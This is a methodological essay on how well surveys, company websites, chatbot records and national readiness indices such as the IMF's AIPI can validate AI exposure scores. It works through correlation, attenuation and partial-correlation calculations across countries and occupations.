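Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues put the Atlanta Fed's questions to almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Most were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Overall, 69% of firms used at least one of the seven kinds of AI. The rate was 78% in the United States, 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia.

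The average of 69% weights each country by its number of responses, so the United Kingdom and Germany, with roughly 2,500 responses each, count for more than the United States, with about 1,000. Yotzov and colleagues describe the American figure as 78% of firms, but Allen reports the same number as weighted by employment and gives 69.4% when each responding firm counts equally. That would put the United States slightly below the United Kingdom, so the order of the countries may depend on the weighting.

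Official statistics in Europe are much lower. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 8% of firms with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in 2023, and 20% in 2025. The gap between that 20% and the 65% in the German executive survey is too wide to be explained by Germany being only one EU country. The size cut-off doesn't explain it either, because the German survey also includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which should lower its figure.

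British data allow a closer comparison, because several surveys cover the same country. *AI Adoption Research*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports on 3,500 telephone interviews from February to May 2025. Interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology, and the department weighted the results to represent businesses by size and sector. The consultancy Technopolis, which worked on the survey, puts adoption at 16%. The Bank of England's panel of executives, the source of Yotzov and colleagues' British data, gave 61% for February to April 2025.

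Part of this gap may reflect firm size, since the Bank of England's panel leaves out businesses with fewer than ten employees. But even among businesses with ten or more employees, the figure from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) was only 35% in 2026, up from 12% in 2023, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption*. The executives' figure had already reached 71% by the winter of 2025–26.

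| Survey | Who answers | What counts as AI | Coverage and weighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | A representative of the business | AI in any business function | All sizes, each firm counted once | 18% (December 2025) |
| Atlanta Fed | Senior executives | Any of seven technologies | All sizes, weighted by employment | 78% (November 2025) |
| Four-country survey | Senior executives | The same seven technologies | Ten or more employees in the UK, smaller firms included in Germany; countries weighted by responses | 69% (winter 2025–26) |
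| Eurostat | Firms | At least one AI technology | Ten or more employees, share of firms | 20% (2025) |
| UK government | Person responsible for technology | At least one AI technology | Weighted by size and sector | 16% (early 2025) |
| ONS | Businesses | AI technologies | Ten or more employees | 35% (2026) |

Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives give better answers because they have an overview of the firm. They also show that their American and British panels have tracked national output and employment closely over the past decade, and that executives forecast their own firms' sales well. This is good evidence that the respondents are real executives who know their business, but weaker evidence that their firms are typical in their use of AI. Executives who join a central bank's panel could be unusually interested in new technology, even if their firms match the economy in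 size and industry.

Managers may not know what their staff do either. DSIT acknowledges that its interviews cannot reveal "shadow" use, AI that employees use without telling their employer. ONS finds that larger businesses are much more likely to be unsure how far their employees use AI. An executive who knows of one pilot project can truthfully say that the firm uses AI, while a technology manager at a comparable firm may think a similar project too small to mention.

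The British government published a second survey in October 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026). It covers whether businesses use AI, how deeply they use it, and what effects they report. The questions about depth should help, because much of the disagreement between surveys probably concerns firms that use AI only a little.

Adoption is growing so fast that the survey date also affects the figures. In the Bank of England's panel, adoption rose by ten points in less than a year, with the same questions. A difference between one country's 2024 figure and another's 2025 figure could therefore have nothing to do with exposure.

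### Adoption measured from company websites

Even the Census Bureau's survey gets only about 20,000 replies at a time, which limits how finely researchers can divide the results by industry or region. In *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms*, Garbers and Gregory (2026) use a language model to read company websites. Their dataset, MAP-AI, covers more than three million firms in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg.

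Garbers and Gregory took archived web pages from 2016 to 2024, about six per firm each year. They gave the model, Magistral Small, one page at a time along with a definition of AI. It returned 1 if the firm engaged in any AI-related activity and 0 if not, with a short explanation. They instructed it to ignore common security tools such as CAPTCHA tests. Once a firm counted as active in AI, they kept it in that category for all later years. On this measure, adoption rose from 1% of firms in 2016 to 12% in 2024.

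To validate the labels, two people reviewed the model's answers for 967 pages. They agreed with 428 of the 487 answers that a page showed AI activity, and with all 480 answers that it did not. They saw the model's answer and reasoning before giving their own judgement, which may have made them more likely to agree.

The reviewers also read the same text as the model, a more serious limit that a blind review would not have removed. The test therefore measures how well the model reads websites, but it can't show how well websites reveal AI use. If a law firm's staff use ChatGPT every day but its website never mentions AI, both the model and the reviewers would answer 0, and their agreement would count as a success.

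Garbers and Gregory also looked for missed users among firms known to work with AI. The model identified 384 of 385 firms with web addresses ending in ".ai" and 525 of 528 listed AI startups. These firms have a strong incentive to advertise their use of AI, so we can learn almost nothing from these results about how often the model misses firms that use AI without advertising it.

The best evidence for MAP-AI's adoption figures is that, across industries, the share of firms it counts as active has a correlation of 0.94 with the share that report using AI in Eurostat's survey. Websites therefore seem to be a good guide to which industries use AI most. The correlation does not show that MAP-AI identifies the right firms within an industry. It would not change if half the AI users in every industry did not mention AI on their websites.

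This comparison could also miss exaggeration, because a fitted line runs through the middle of the points whatever their level. Garbers and Gregory take the presence of industries on both sides of the line as evidence against systematic overstatement. But if firms in every industry doubled their claims, the line would become steeper and industries would still fall on both sides of it. Comparing the two percentages directly, among firms of the same size, would be a better check.

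The measure also gives a shop that advertises a chatbot nobody uses the same weight as a bank that relies on machine learning to detect fraud. Because firms never leave the category, one empty claim or classification error affects every later year. "AI-related activity" includes developing, researching and investing in AI as well as using it. In 2024, only 46.6% of the active firms had the role of "adopter or innovative user", though a firm could have several roles and about 15% of the websites gave too little information to assign one.

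These problems affect tests of exposure indices. Garbers and Gregory found that accounting and legal services score very high on the industry version of the AIOE, but few of these firms mention AI on their websites. They suggest that regulation, skills or organisation may hold adoption back in highly exposed industries. Lawyers and accountants also have less reason than software companies to advertise the tools they use, so the mismatch could easily come from the website data rather than the exposure index. In the American surveys, professional services, the sector that includes both, ranks near the top for adoption. But the sector also includes computer services and consulting, so its ranking doesn't show how widely legal and accounting firms use AI.

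### What chatbot records leave out

Records of chatbot conversations do not depend on what people remember or choose to advertise. AI companies use a classifier to match conversations to O*NET tasks and publish each task's share of the total. These shares provide far more detail than a survey of firms, but they are easy to misread.

Bick and colleagues compared data from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot with answers from workers. They surveyed about 5,000 people in each of four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey. Respondents gave their occupation, and those in work saw the ten most important tasks that O*NET lists for it. The workers selected the tasks they did and those for which they regularly used generative AI. To make the comparison, the researchers calculated how this AI use was distributed across 332 work activities.

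| Sources compared | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Worker survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Worker survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Worker survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |

Every ordinary correlation is below 0.4, even between two chatbots. The rank correlations are higher because much of the disagreement comes from a few very large categories. One activity accounts for 50% to 64% of the total squared difference between the survey and each chatbot.

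For ChatGPT, that activity is editing written materials or documents. It accounts for just over 15% of chats, yet O*NET lists it only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. Far more people edit text at work, but O*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. A classifier given a request to improve a paragraph has no information about whether it came from a lawyer, a teacher or a professional editor, so it assigns the general label.

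The chat records correctly show that people use ChatGPT a great deal for editing. The error arises when researchers use O*NET to convert tasks into occupations, because they credit editors with work that lawyers and teachers did. An exposure index that rates lawyers highly will then look worse than it should. Grouping the activities more broadly removes some of the disagreement. With only nine categories, the correlation between ChatGPT and Claude rises to 0.94. The survey's correlation rises to 0.58 with ChatGPT and 0.56 with Claude, but is still only 0.20 with Copilot.

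Even a perfect classifier would not turn chat shares into adoption rates. Bick and colleagues express the number of chats about a task as

C = ω × a × n

where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and n is the number of chats needed each time. Suppose that writing e-mails makes up 20% of work and that 10% of those who do it use AI, while statistical analysis makes up 2% of work and 50% use AI. If both need the same number of chats, e-mail will produce twice as many, although the adoption rate is five times as high for statistics.

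One task may take a single question and another a long exchange, which adds to the problem. The companies also count differently. OpenAI classifies individual messages, while Anthropic and Microsoft classify whole conversations.

Chat shares also leave out people who don't use AI. They add up to 100%, so if adoption doubled for every task, the shares would stay the same. Only a survey, or some other count of the people who do a task, can show whether 5% or 50% of them use AI.

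The worker survey also has weaknesses. It covers only ten tasks per occupation, uses a paid online panel and relies on people to notice when they are using AI. Someone who accepts automatic writing suggestions may not think of them as generative AI, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. The survey's advantage for testing an exposure index is that it includes non-users and records each worker's occupation.

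Each chatbot also attracts different people. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones, but 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations. Measures built from conversation records therefore mix what AI can do in an occupation with how many of its workers the platform reaches.

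Yin and Ogut used such measures to estimate how AI exposure had affected employment since 2022, keeping the statistical model the same and changing only the source of the conversation data. Across ten versions, the largest estimated effect was 1.9 times the smallest. In a separate comparison within Claude, exposure was linked to lower employment in the consumer data, while the estimate from the enterprise data was positive but not statistically significant. The change of sign is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, but the estimates still varied depending on which of the company's data were used.

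Yin and Ogut propose reweighting the conversations to match the occupations of the American workforce. In one combined measure, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers then replace statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top. The new leaders are all large occupations, which suggests the reweighted ranking partly reflects how many people do each job. Reweighting also cannot show how non-users would use AI. It is mainly useful for testing whether a result depends on who uses the platform.

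### How error changes a correlation

If the errors in a measure are random, we can calculate how much they weaken a correlation. As with the raters in the previous section, a measure's reliability is the share of its variation that is not random noise. The formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Random noise in the exposure index and the adoption measure makes each more spread out but does not make them move together more, so the correlation between them falls. This is called attenuation. If exposure and adoption truly have a correlation of 0.8, the index has a reliability of 0.7 and the adoption measure has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.47. Squaring that would suggest that exposure explains 22% of the variation in adoption, when the true figure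 is 64%.

In the worker survey by Bick and colleagues, adoption rates for work activities in November 2025 had correlations of 0.73 to 0.76 with those in the other three rounds, which suggests a reliability of roughly 0.75. At that reliability, even a perfect index could reach a correlation of only about 0.87 with a single round. Pooling all four rounds raises the reliability to 0.92 and the ceiling to 0.96, according to the averaging formula from the previous section. Random error in the pooled survey therefore cannot explain a weak correlation with an index.

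Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, but the result depends heavily on the reliabilities they assume. In the first example, assuming a reliability of 0.3 instead of 0.5 for the adoption measure would turn the observed correlation of 0.47 into an estimated true correlation of 1.03, which is impossible. A smaller error would give a plausible number that makes a mediocre index look excellent.

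The formula also assumes that the errors in each measure have nothing to do with the true values or with the errors in the other measure. Systematic errors break this assumption, and they can push a correlation in either direction. If law firms use AI but rarely mention it online, an accurate index will correlate too weakly with website data. If an index overrates computing jobs and a chatbot attracts programmers, the correlation will be too strong. When the errors in the two measures correlate with each other, there is a second term:

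observed r = true r × √(Rx × Ry) + error r × √((1 − Rx) × (1 − Ry))

Here Rx and Ry are the two reliabilities, and "error r" is the correlation between the errors. With the same reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, but a true correlation of only 0.3 and an error correlation of 0.6, the first term is 0.18 and the second is 0.23, so the observed correlation is 0.41. More than half of it comes from shared error, and correcting for attenuation would make the mistake worse by raising the estimate to about 0.69.

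Repeating the measurement will not reveal this kind of error. Yin and Ogut found rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 between releases of the Claude data, which would normally indicate high reliability, but none of the platform measures they examined had a correlation above 0.41 with workers' own reports of using AI. Small survey samples for individual occupations probably explain part of that gap. But every Claude release also overrepresents programmers, so the releases correlate with one another partly because they share that bias.

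## Does agreement with a national AI readiness index validate an exposure score?

Most of the adoption surveys described above cover rich countries, so they can't test an index that also scores Bangladesh and Mozambique. Readiness indices cover almost the whole world. Garg and colleagues compared the Atlas with the best known, the IMF's AIPI, and found a correlation of 0.90 between the AIPI and the AI-material share, higher than any of the Atlas's correlations with older exposure indices. But both measures correlate even more strongly with national income, so the 0.90 correlation does much less to validate the Atlas than its size suggests.

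### What the AIPI contains

The IMF released the index as a public dashboard in June 2024, with scores for 174 economies, as Melina (2024), in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, describes. The documentation for the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* lists the indicators in its four dimensions:

- Digital infrastructure covers internet users, phone and broadband subscriptions, the cost of internet access, secure servers, postal reliability, mobile payments and online public services.
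- Human capital and labour-market policies cover schooling, education spending, digital skills, science and engineering graduates, wage flexibility, labour mobility, retraining and social protection.
- Innovation and economic integration cover research spending, publications and patents in frontier technologies, credit to the private sector, trade barriers, and the movement of capital and people.
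- Regulation and ethics cover how well the law adapts to digital business, and how effective and accountable the government is.

Very little of the AIPI is specific to AI. Its frontier-technology indicator counts AI-related research and patents, but no indicator measures whether anyone uses AI. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) lists the AIPI's reliance on broad indicators and the number of indicators based on people's perceptions as limitations.

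To put the indicators on a common scale, the IMF converts each one to a number between 0 and 1:

(x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If internet use ranged from 10 to 100 users per 100 people, a country with 55 would score 0.5. The IMF averages the indicators within each dimension and then averages the four dimensions.

Because the dimensions have equal weight, an indicator can count for more when its dimension has fewer indicators. The list has ten indicators for digital infrastructure and two for regulation. If indicators count equally within each dimension, each infrastructure indicator makes up 2.5% of the score and each regulation indicator 12.5%. Both regulation indicators come from surveys of perceptions, so each measure of opinion about a country's laws counts five times as much as its number of internet users.

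The IMF also derived the weights statistically, from how the indicators vary together, and got equivalent results. The choice of weights therefore seems to matter little, probably because most of the indicators rise together as countries get richer.

The IMF argues that each indicator should help with AI adoption, but for some indicators the opposite could also help. For example, flexible wages may help firms compete for AI talent, but the IMF concedes that centralised bargaining could encourage retraining. It also warns that nobody yet knows which institutions an economy needs to adopt AI widely, and it advises against using the index to rank countries.

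The IMF scores describe 2023 and had not been updated when Tran retrieved them in October 2026 for *Who Can Change Course?* (2026). Some of the inputs are older still, because the IMF takes the latest available figure for each indicator and uses ten-year averages for education spending and science graduates. The Atlas describes conditions around 2026. This gap probably does little harm to a comparison of countries, because schooling and broadband coverage change slowly, but it would matter more if the index were used to track progress.

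Missing data are a bigger problem for the poorest countries. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies because it had less than a quarter of the data for one of their dimensions. South Sudan, which has the lowest exposure in the Atlas, was one of the nine.

### Do readiness indices agree with each other?

The main alternative with global coverage is the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. Earlier editions measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. It scores 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

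China rose from 23rd to 8th in that edition. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's capabilities and think even 8th place is probably too low, since outsiders can see little of what China's government does with AI. But the method also changed that year, so we can't tell from the rankings alone how much of the rise reflects changes in China. The AIPI ranked China 31st.

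The Oxford index includes some adoption data among its inputs, so testing whether it predicts adoption would be partly circular. The AIPI avoids this problem because it contains no data on AI use.

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared seven indices of AI readiness, capacity and governance. The Oxford index and the AIPI had a correlation of 0.93, but the average across all pairs was 0.33. The AIPI's correlation with Stanford University's AI Vibrancy Tool, which tracks research, investment and talent, was 0.32. Estonia ranked 5th on the AIPI and 32nd on an index of AI capacity from the news company Tortoise Media. A researcher could therefore reach a very different conclusion about the same exposure score by picking a different readiness index.

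The low average partly reflects which countries the indices cover. The Stanford tool covers only 36 countries, most of them fairly advanced in AI, and correlations tend to be lower when countries are more alike. The two indices that agree best also have the widest coverage, and a wide range of incomes makes any two measures of development more likely to agree.

Levy Yeyati makes five criticisms of these indices. They define readiness differently, measure what is easy to count, lag behind the technology, apply the same standard to rich and poor countries, and encourage governments to "invest for the index". The second criticism is the most relevant to the Atlas. Countries that publish AI strategies and statistics in English tend to score better than countries whose progress is informal or documented in Spanish or Portuguese. A language model trained mainly on English text about countries could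 easily have the same bias, which would raise its agreement with a readiness index without making either more accurate.

### Removing national income

The correlation between the AI-material share and the AIPI covers 117 countries. To three decimal places it is 0.899. Over roughly the same countries, the AI-material share has a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of GDP per capita, and the AIPI has one of 0.91. (Taking the logarithm means that a doubling of income counts the same in a poor country as in a rich one.)

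Log GDP per capita, if treated as an AI exposure index and tested against the AIPI, would score 0.91, slightly higher than the Atlas. Since national income can pass this check, passing it is almost no evidence that an index measures exposure to AI.

Levy Yeyati finds a weaker link with income. In that paper, log GDP per capita and a marker for Latin America together explain 43% of the variation in the AIPI, whereas a correlation of 0.91 implies that income alone explains 83%. But another comparison in the same paper lists 308 countries with AIPI scores, far more than the index covers. If those data also went into the regression, repeated or mismatched entries could have lowered the 43% figure. The 83% figure also fits better with a World Bank blog post on the index, which describes high-income countries dominating the top and most low- and middle-income countries trailing far behind.

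A partial correlation measures how much agreement remains after accounting for income. One way to calculate it is to predict each country's AI-material share from its log GDP per capita, do the same for its AIPI score, and correlate the two sets of prediction errors. A positive correlation means that countries with more AI-material exposure than expected for their income also tend to be better prepared than expected.

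There is also a formula that needs only the three ordinary correlations:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

Here x is the AI-material share, y is the AIPI and z is log GDP per capita. The numerator is 0.899 − 0.92 × 0.91 = 0.062. The denominator is √(0.154 × 0.172) = 0.163. Their ratio is 0.38.

Garg and colleagues report 0.417, and rounding can account for nearly all of the gap. When x and y both follow income so closely, the formula divides one small number by another, and tiny changes in the inputs change the result a lot. Correlations that round to 0.92 and 0.91 could produce anything from about 0.34 to 0.42. The usual 95% confidence interval for 0.417 is also wide, roughly 0.25 to 0.56, and it assumes that neighbouring countries are independent, which they are not.

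The partial correlation of 0.417 applies only to the variation that income leaves unexplained. Income alone accounts for about 85% of the variation in the AI-material share. The AIPI accounts for 17% of the remaining 15%, so adding it to a prediction based on income would raise the share explained from about 85% to 87%.

Even this remainder may have nothing to do with AI, because GDP per capita is an imperfect measure of development. An oil exporter, for example, can have a high income but weak schools and an ineffective government. Both the Atlas and the AIPI might score it lower than its income suggests, and this would show up in the partial correlation as agreement beyond income.

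This explanation could account for all the observed correlations. Suppose that all three measures are just imperfect readings of a country's general development, which has a correlation of 0.953 with the AI-material share, 0.943 with the AIPI and 0.965 with log GDP per capita. If nothing else connects the measures, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with development. This gives 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91, the figures Garg and colleagues observed. The partial correlation would still be 0.38, even though neither index would contain any information about AI beyond the level of development. The calculation doesn't prove that this is what happened, since many sets of three correlations would fit this explanation, but it can't be ruled out from the data.

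A second result supports the same conclusion. Overall exposure in the Atlas, which includes machinery and ordinary software, correlates with the AIPI at 0.88, almost as strongly as the AI-material share does. Its rank correlation is slightly higher, at 0.95 against 0.93. If the AIPI were measuring something specific to AI, we would expect the AI-material share to have clearly higher correlations.

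### Which parts of readiness agree with the Atlas?

The four dimensions of the AIPI give very different results once income is removed:

| AIPI dimension | Countries | Correlation with AI-material share | After removing income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 122 | 0.914 | 0.498 |
| Human capital and labour-market policies | 121 | 0.858 | 0.378 |
| Regulation and ethics | 122 | 0.835 | 0.319 |
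| Innovation and economic integration | 118 | 0.750 | 0.070 |
| Whole index | 117 | 0.899 | 0.417 |

Digital infrastructure keeps the most agreement, which makes sense for a measure of whether ordinary workplaces could use AI. A country with better internet access than its income suggests should be able to automate more office work. The innovation and integration dimension keeps almost none, and its correlation of 0.070 across 118 countries could easily be due to chance. This dimension contains the AIPI's only indicator of AI research and patents. It may be a poor match because it also includes tariffs, credit and capital controls, and because a country can use AI without inventing any. Testing the AI research indicator separately would help to distinguish between these explanations.

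Garg and colleagues also analysed which national characteristics best predict the share of tasks rated as exposed in the Atlas. Across 68 countries, income and internet use contributed the most, followed by schooling, government effectiveness, regulatory quality and human capital. The AIPI includes internet use, schooling and government effectiveness among its indicators. The two measures therefore agree partly because the language model's ratings vary with conditions that the IMF included in its index.

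Agreement with a readiness index could be a sign that the exposure ratings are sensible. Disagreements between the two measures are harder to learn from. Garg and colleagues suggest that the Atlas gives relatively more AI-material exposure to economies where particular sectors have deployed AI, and less to economies whose readiness scores are higher than workplace conditions would suggest. This may be right, but almost any disagreement could fit one of these two descriptions. A better test would be to predict, before looking at the scores, which countries should differ and in which direction.

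### Agreement within income groups

Another way to account for income is to compare countries only with others in the same World Bank income group. The table also shows the foundation-model-like share from the earlier comparison of indices.

| Income group | Countries | AI-material share and AIPI | Foundation-model-like share and AIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 0.718 | 0.710 |
| Lower-middle | 35 | 0.839 | 0.826 |
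| Upper-middle | 25 | 0.897 | 0.814 |
| High | 41 | 0.504 | 0.038 |

The correlations within the first three income groups show that the language model's scores depend on more than income group. If they didn't, every country in a group would get the same score, and there would be no correlation within the group. The model must be using the country's name to make finer distinctions, and these agree well with the IMF's.

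However, each group still contains richer and poorer countries, so income can produce a correlation within a group too. The 0.897 for upper-middle-income countries is therefore not a stricter version of the 0.417 above. A partial correlation within each group would be stricter, but imprecise with only 19 to 41 countries in each group.

Garg and colleagues attribute the weaker result in high-income countries to the AIPI approaching its ceiling there, but the overall scores are not close to the maximum of 1. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* gives the leading scores as 0.80 for Singapore, 0.78 for Denmark and 0.77 for the United States. Some individual indicators, such as the share of people online, may have reached a ceiling. A simpler explanation is that rich countries differ less from one another, so errors in the measures make up more of the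 variation.

Suppose two indices measure the same thing with independent errors, each with a variance of 1. If the true values have a variance of 4 across countries, the correlation between the indices will be 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Within a group of countries whose true values have a variance of only 1, the correlation falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, although both indices are as accurate as before.

This could explain a fall from about 0.9 to 0.5 for the AI-material share. It explains less well why the foundation-model-like share, the part of the Atlas closest to what people now mean by AI, has essentially no correlation with the AIPI among rich countries.

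### Why a stable correlation is not a valid one

Garg and colleagues recalculated the correlation 117 times, leaving out a different country each time. It stayed between 0.897 and 0.905. Leaving out both the United States and China changed it from 0.899 to 0.898.

Removing countries one at a time is a worthwhile check, because a few extreme countries can create a high correlation in a small sample. But it only shows that no single country is responsible for the result. It cannot detect a cause that affects all 117 countries. If every score in the Atlas only reflected national income, for example, the correlation would be just as stable without Kenya or Norway.

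### Recall and circularity

The Atlas does not use the AIPI as an input, and its prompt contains no national statistics. This rules out the most direct kind of circularity, but the model may have learned the relevant information in training.

A language model could give a task in Bangladesh a low score for at least three reasons. Its training data might contain enough about Bangladeshi workplaces to indicate that few of them keep the digital records the technology needs. The model might lower the score only because Bangladesh is fairly poor. Or its training data might include Bangladesh's AIPI score of 0.38, which appeared in news coverage of the index in 2024. All three would produce agreement with the AIPI, but only the first would make the score a real assessment of the task.

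Researchers could try to separate these explanations by asking the model to state each country's AIPI score from memory and noting its errors. If the Atlas follows the model's mistaken figures more closely than the real ones, recall is a likely explanation. They could also replace the country's name with a description of its electricity supply, wages and record-keeping, then change one condition at a time. If the model bases its scores on these conditions, it should give automated invoicing a lower score when the invoices are on paper, even if the country is rich.

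The model's explanations for its labels offer a little support for the first possibility. Garg and colleagues removed the place names from them and compared pairs in which the same task was labelled exposed in one country but not in another. Explanations for exposed tasks more often mentioned equipment, structured records and digital systems, while those for unexposed tasks more often mentioned scattered information, local knowledge and personal trust. These reasons are plausible, but a model that based its labels on a country's wealth could write the same reasons afterwards.

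The problem is more obvious for exposure measures that already include a readiness index. Garg and colleagues note that some international studies start from fixed scores and use such an index to add differences between countries. If a researcher multiplies a fixed score by the AIPI, the result will automatically correlate with the AIPI. Suppose exposure and readiness are unrelated and their logarithms have equal variance. The logarithm of their product will still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the logarithm of readiness, because readiness supplies half of its variation.

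A similar issue affects scores that researchers fill in from national statistics. Lewandowski and colleagues did this for the 55 countries in their data that had no worker surveys. A comparison with the AIPI should use only the countries with surveys, or it will partly test whether one set of development statistics correlates with another.

### The case against removing income

The partial correlation leaves out some agreement that is not bias, because exposure in the Atlas depends on local costs and conditions. Richer countries tend to have better internet access, more machinery, more digital records and higher wages, all of which make automation easier or more worthwhile. A credible country-specific exposure score should therefore rise with income.

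Whether to control for income depends on how income affects the scores. If income leads to better infrastructure, and better infrastructure leads to more exposure, then controlling for income also removes much of what the index is supposed to measure. If the model simply gives countries higher scores for being rich, then controlling for income removes a bias. Both explanations predict the same three correlations, so adjusting those correlations statistically cannot show which is right.

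Comparing countries with similar incomes but different conditions is more informative. The World Bank post describes research that looks for countries whose AIPI scores are higher than their economic structure would predict. If the Atlas also scores these countries above others with the same income, that would support its scores, especially if the difference appears in tasks that depend on what each country does well. For example, good digital infrastructure should raise exposure much more for bookkeeping than for bricklaying. A national average hides such differences between tasks, but the Atlas has the task scores needed to look for them.

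### Do readiness indices predict adoption?

Even if the agreement between the Atlas and the AIPI were entirely real, it would show only that exposure is higher where conditions for adoption are better. Garg and colleagues state this limit, describing preparedness as a measure of enabling conditions and not of adoption. To draw conclusions about actual use from this agreement, we would need evidence that the AIPI predicts who adopts AI.

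AIPI scores do not closely track AI adoption among the countries at the top of the index. Singapore, Denmark and the United States score within 0.03 of one another. Yet 61% of people in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, which ranked 24th, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index as reported in GeekWire's *Etzioni on AI*. The National's *UAE among top nations in AI adoption and talent retention* (2026) reports that the same Stanford study found adoption well above the level predicted by income in Singapore, and below it in the United States and Denmark.

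Three countries cannot disprove a general relationship. Adoption also correlates strongly with GDP per capita in the Stanford data, so the AIPI would almost certainly correlate with adoption across many countries. The question is again whether the AIPI improves predictions of adoption beyond what income alone provides. This is a demanding test. Murugan and colleagues found that their exposure index added essentially nothing to predictions of national AI use once the model included income and the share of white-collar workers.

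There is some evidence that particular conditions matter. The Milken Institute's *Examining Gap Between AI Use and Impact* reports that financial services, especially access to finance, are strongly associated with the share of firms using AI across countries, while transparency and public governance are most strongly associated with deeper adoption. The AIPI includes similar indicators for credit and government effectiveness. But the Milken Institute used its own index rather than the AIPI, and richer countries usually have better governance and easier access to finance, so these associations may also reflect income.

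The Atlas paper comes close to a direct test but does not provide one. Its baseline model of AI use by European firms includes preparedness, but the published comparison does not show how well the model would do without it, so we cannot tell whether the readiness index improved the model.

AI adoption may come before readiness. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on assessments of 26 countries to examine what readiness means once adoption is under way. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot before the government has passed an AI law or retrained its workers, and that use may prompt the government to act. So if readiness and adoption measured in the same year are correlated, either could have influenced the other.

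The AIPI's scores describe 2023, before most of the growth in adoption, so later adoption cannot have influenced them. So researchers could check whether AI use grew faster over the following three years in countries that scored higher than their income predicted.

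## Do national exposure scores predict how much AI people use?

AI companies' records of chatbot use test an exposure index more directly than readiness scores do, and they cover many poorer countries that have no adoption surveys. National exposure scores correlate strongly with recorded use, but a country's income and its share of office jobs explain most of the correlation. Exposure scores are better at predicting the share of a country's AI use that is for work.

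### Three measures of national use

Murugan and colleagues carried out the fullest test of this kind. They compared their employment-weighted index, which uses the ILO's occupation scores, with three measures of use:

- Claude use per 100,000 working-age people during one week of February 2026 (114 countries)
- each country's rank in ChatGPT messages per person in 2025 (88 countries)
- Microsoft's estimate of the percentage of working-age people who used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026 (106 countries)

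Exposure alone explains 77% of the variation in Claude use, 81% in ChatGPT ranks and 61% in Microsoft's adoption rate. Countries that score 0.10 higher on exposure, roughly the gap between India (0.217) and the United States (0.323), tend to have about 12 times as much Claude use per person and about 20 more AI users per 100 working-age people on Microsoft's measure.

Even so, adoption can differ widely between countries with nearly the same exposure. Norway, France, Denmark and the United States all have exposure scores between 0.319 and 0.324. Yet adoption was 45% in Norway, 41% in France, 27% in Denmark and 26% in the United States, according to an earlier edition of Microsoft's figures, published in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The United Arab Emirates, with an exposure score of 0.281, had the highest adoption rate, 59%. Brazil has about the same exposure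 score but was not in the top 30 for adoption.

The results do not show that exposure predicts ChatGPT use better than it predicts Microsoft's adoption rate, because the three tests use different scales and cover different countries. Murugan and colleagues used the logarithm of Claude use, ranks for ChatGPT and plain percentages for Microsoft. Logarithms and ranks shrink the differences among the countries with the heaviest use, so outliers like the Emirates weaken the fit less.

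### What income and office work already explain

In a harder test, Murugan and colleagues checked whether exposure improves a prediction that already uses two simpler facts about a country: the logarithm of national income per head and the white-collar share (the percentage of workers who are managers, professionals, technicians or clerks). The table gives R² for each combination.

| Predictors in the model | Claude use | ChatGPT rank | Microsoft adoption rate |
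|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.769 | 0.812 | 0.611 |
| White-collar share | 0.792 | 0.828 | 0.651 |
| Income | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.599 |
| Income and exposure | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.641 |
| Income and white-collar share | 0.863 | 0.908 | 0.670 |
| All three | 0.863 | 0.909 | 0.671 |

Adding exposure to a model that already includes income and white-collar share raises R² by at most 0.001. White-collar share alone predicts all three outcomes better than exposure does, and income alone predicts Claude and ChatGPT use better than either.

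Exposure improves predictions of AI use when it is added to income alone. The figures in the table imply that, after controlling for income, the partial correlation between exposure and use is 0.32 for Claude, 0.37 for ChatGPT and 0.32 for Microsoft. White-collar share, which requires no AI ratings, is a better predictor, with partial correlations of 0.40, 0.52 and 0.42 by the same calculation.

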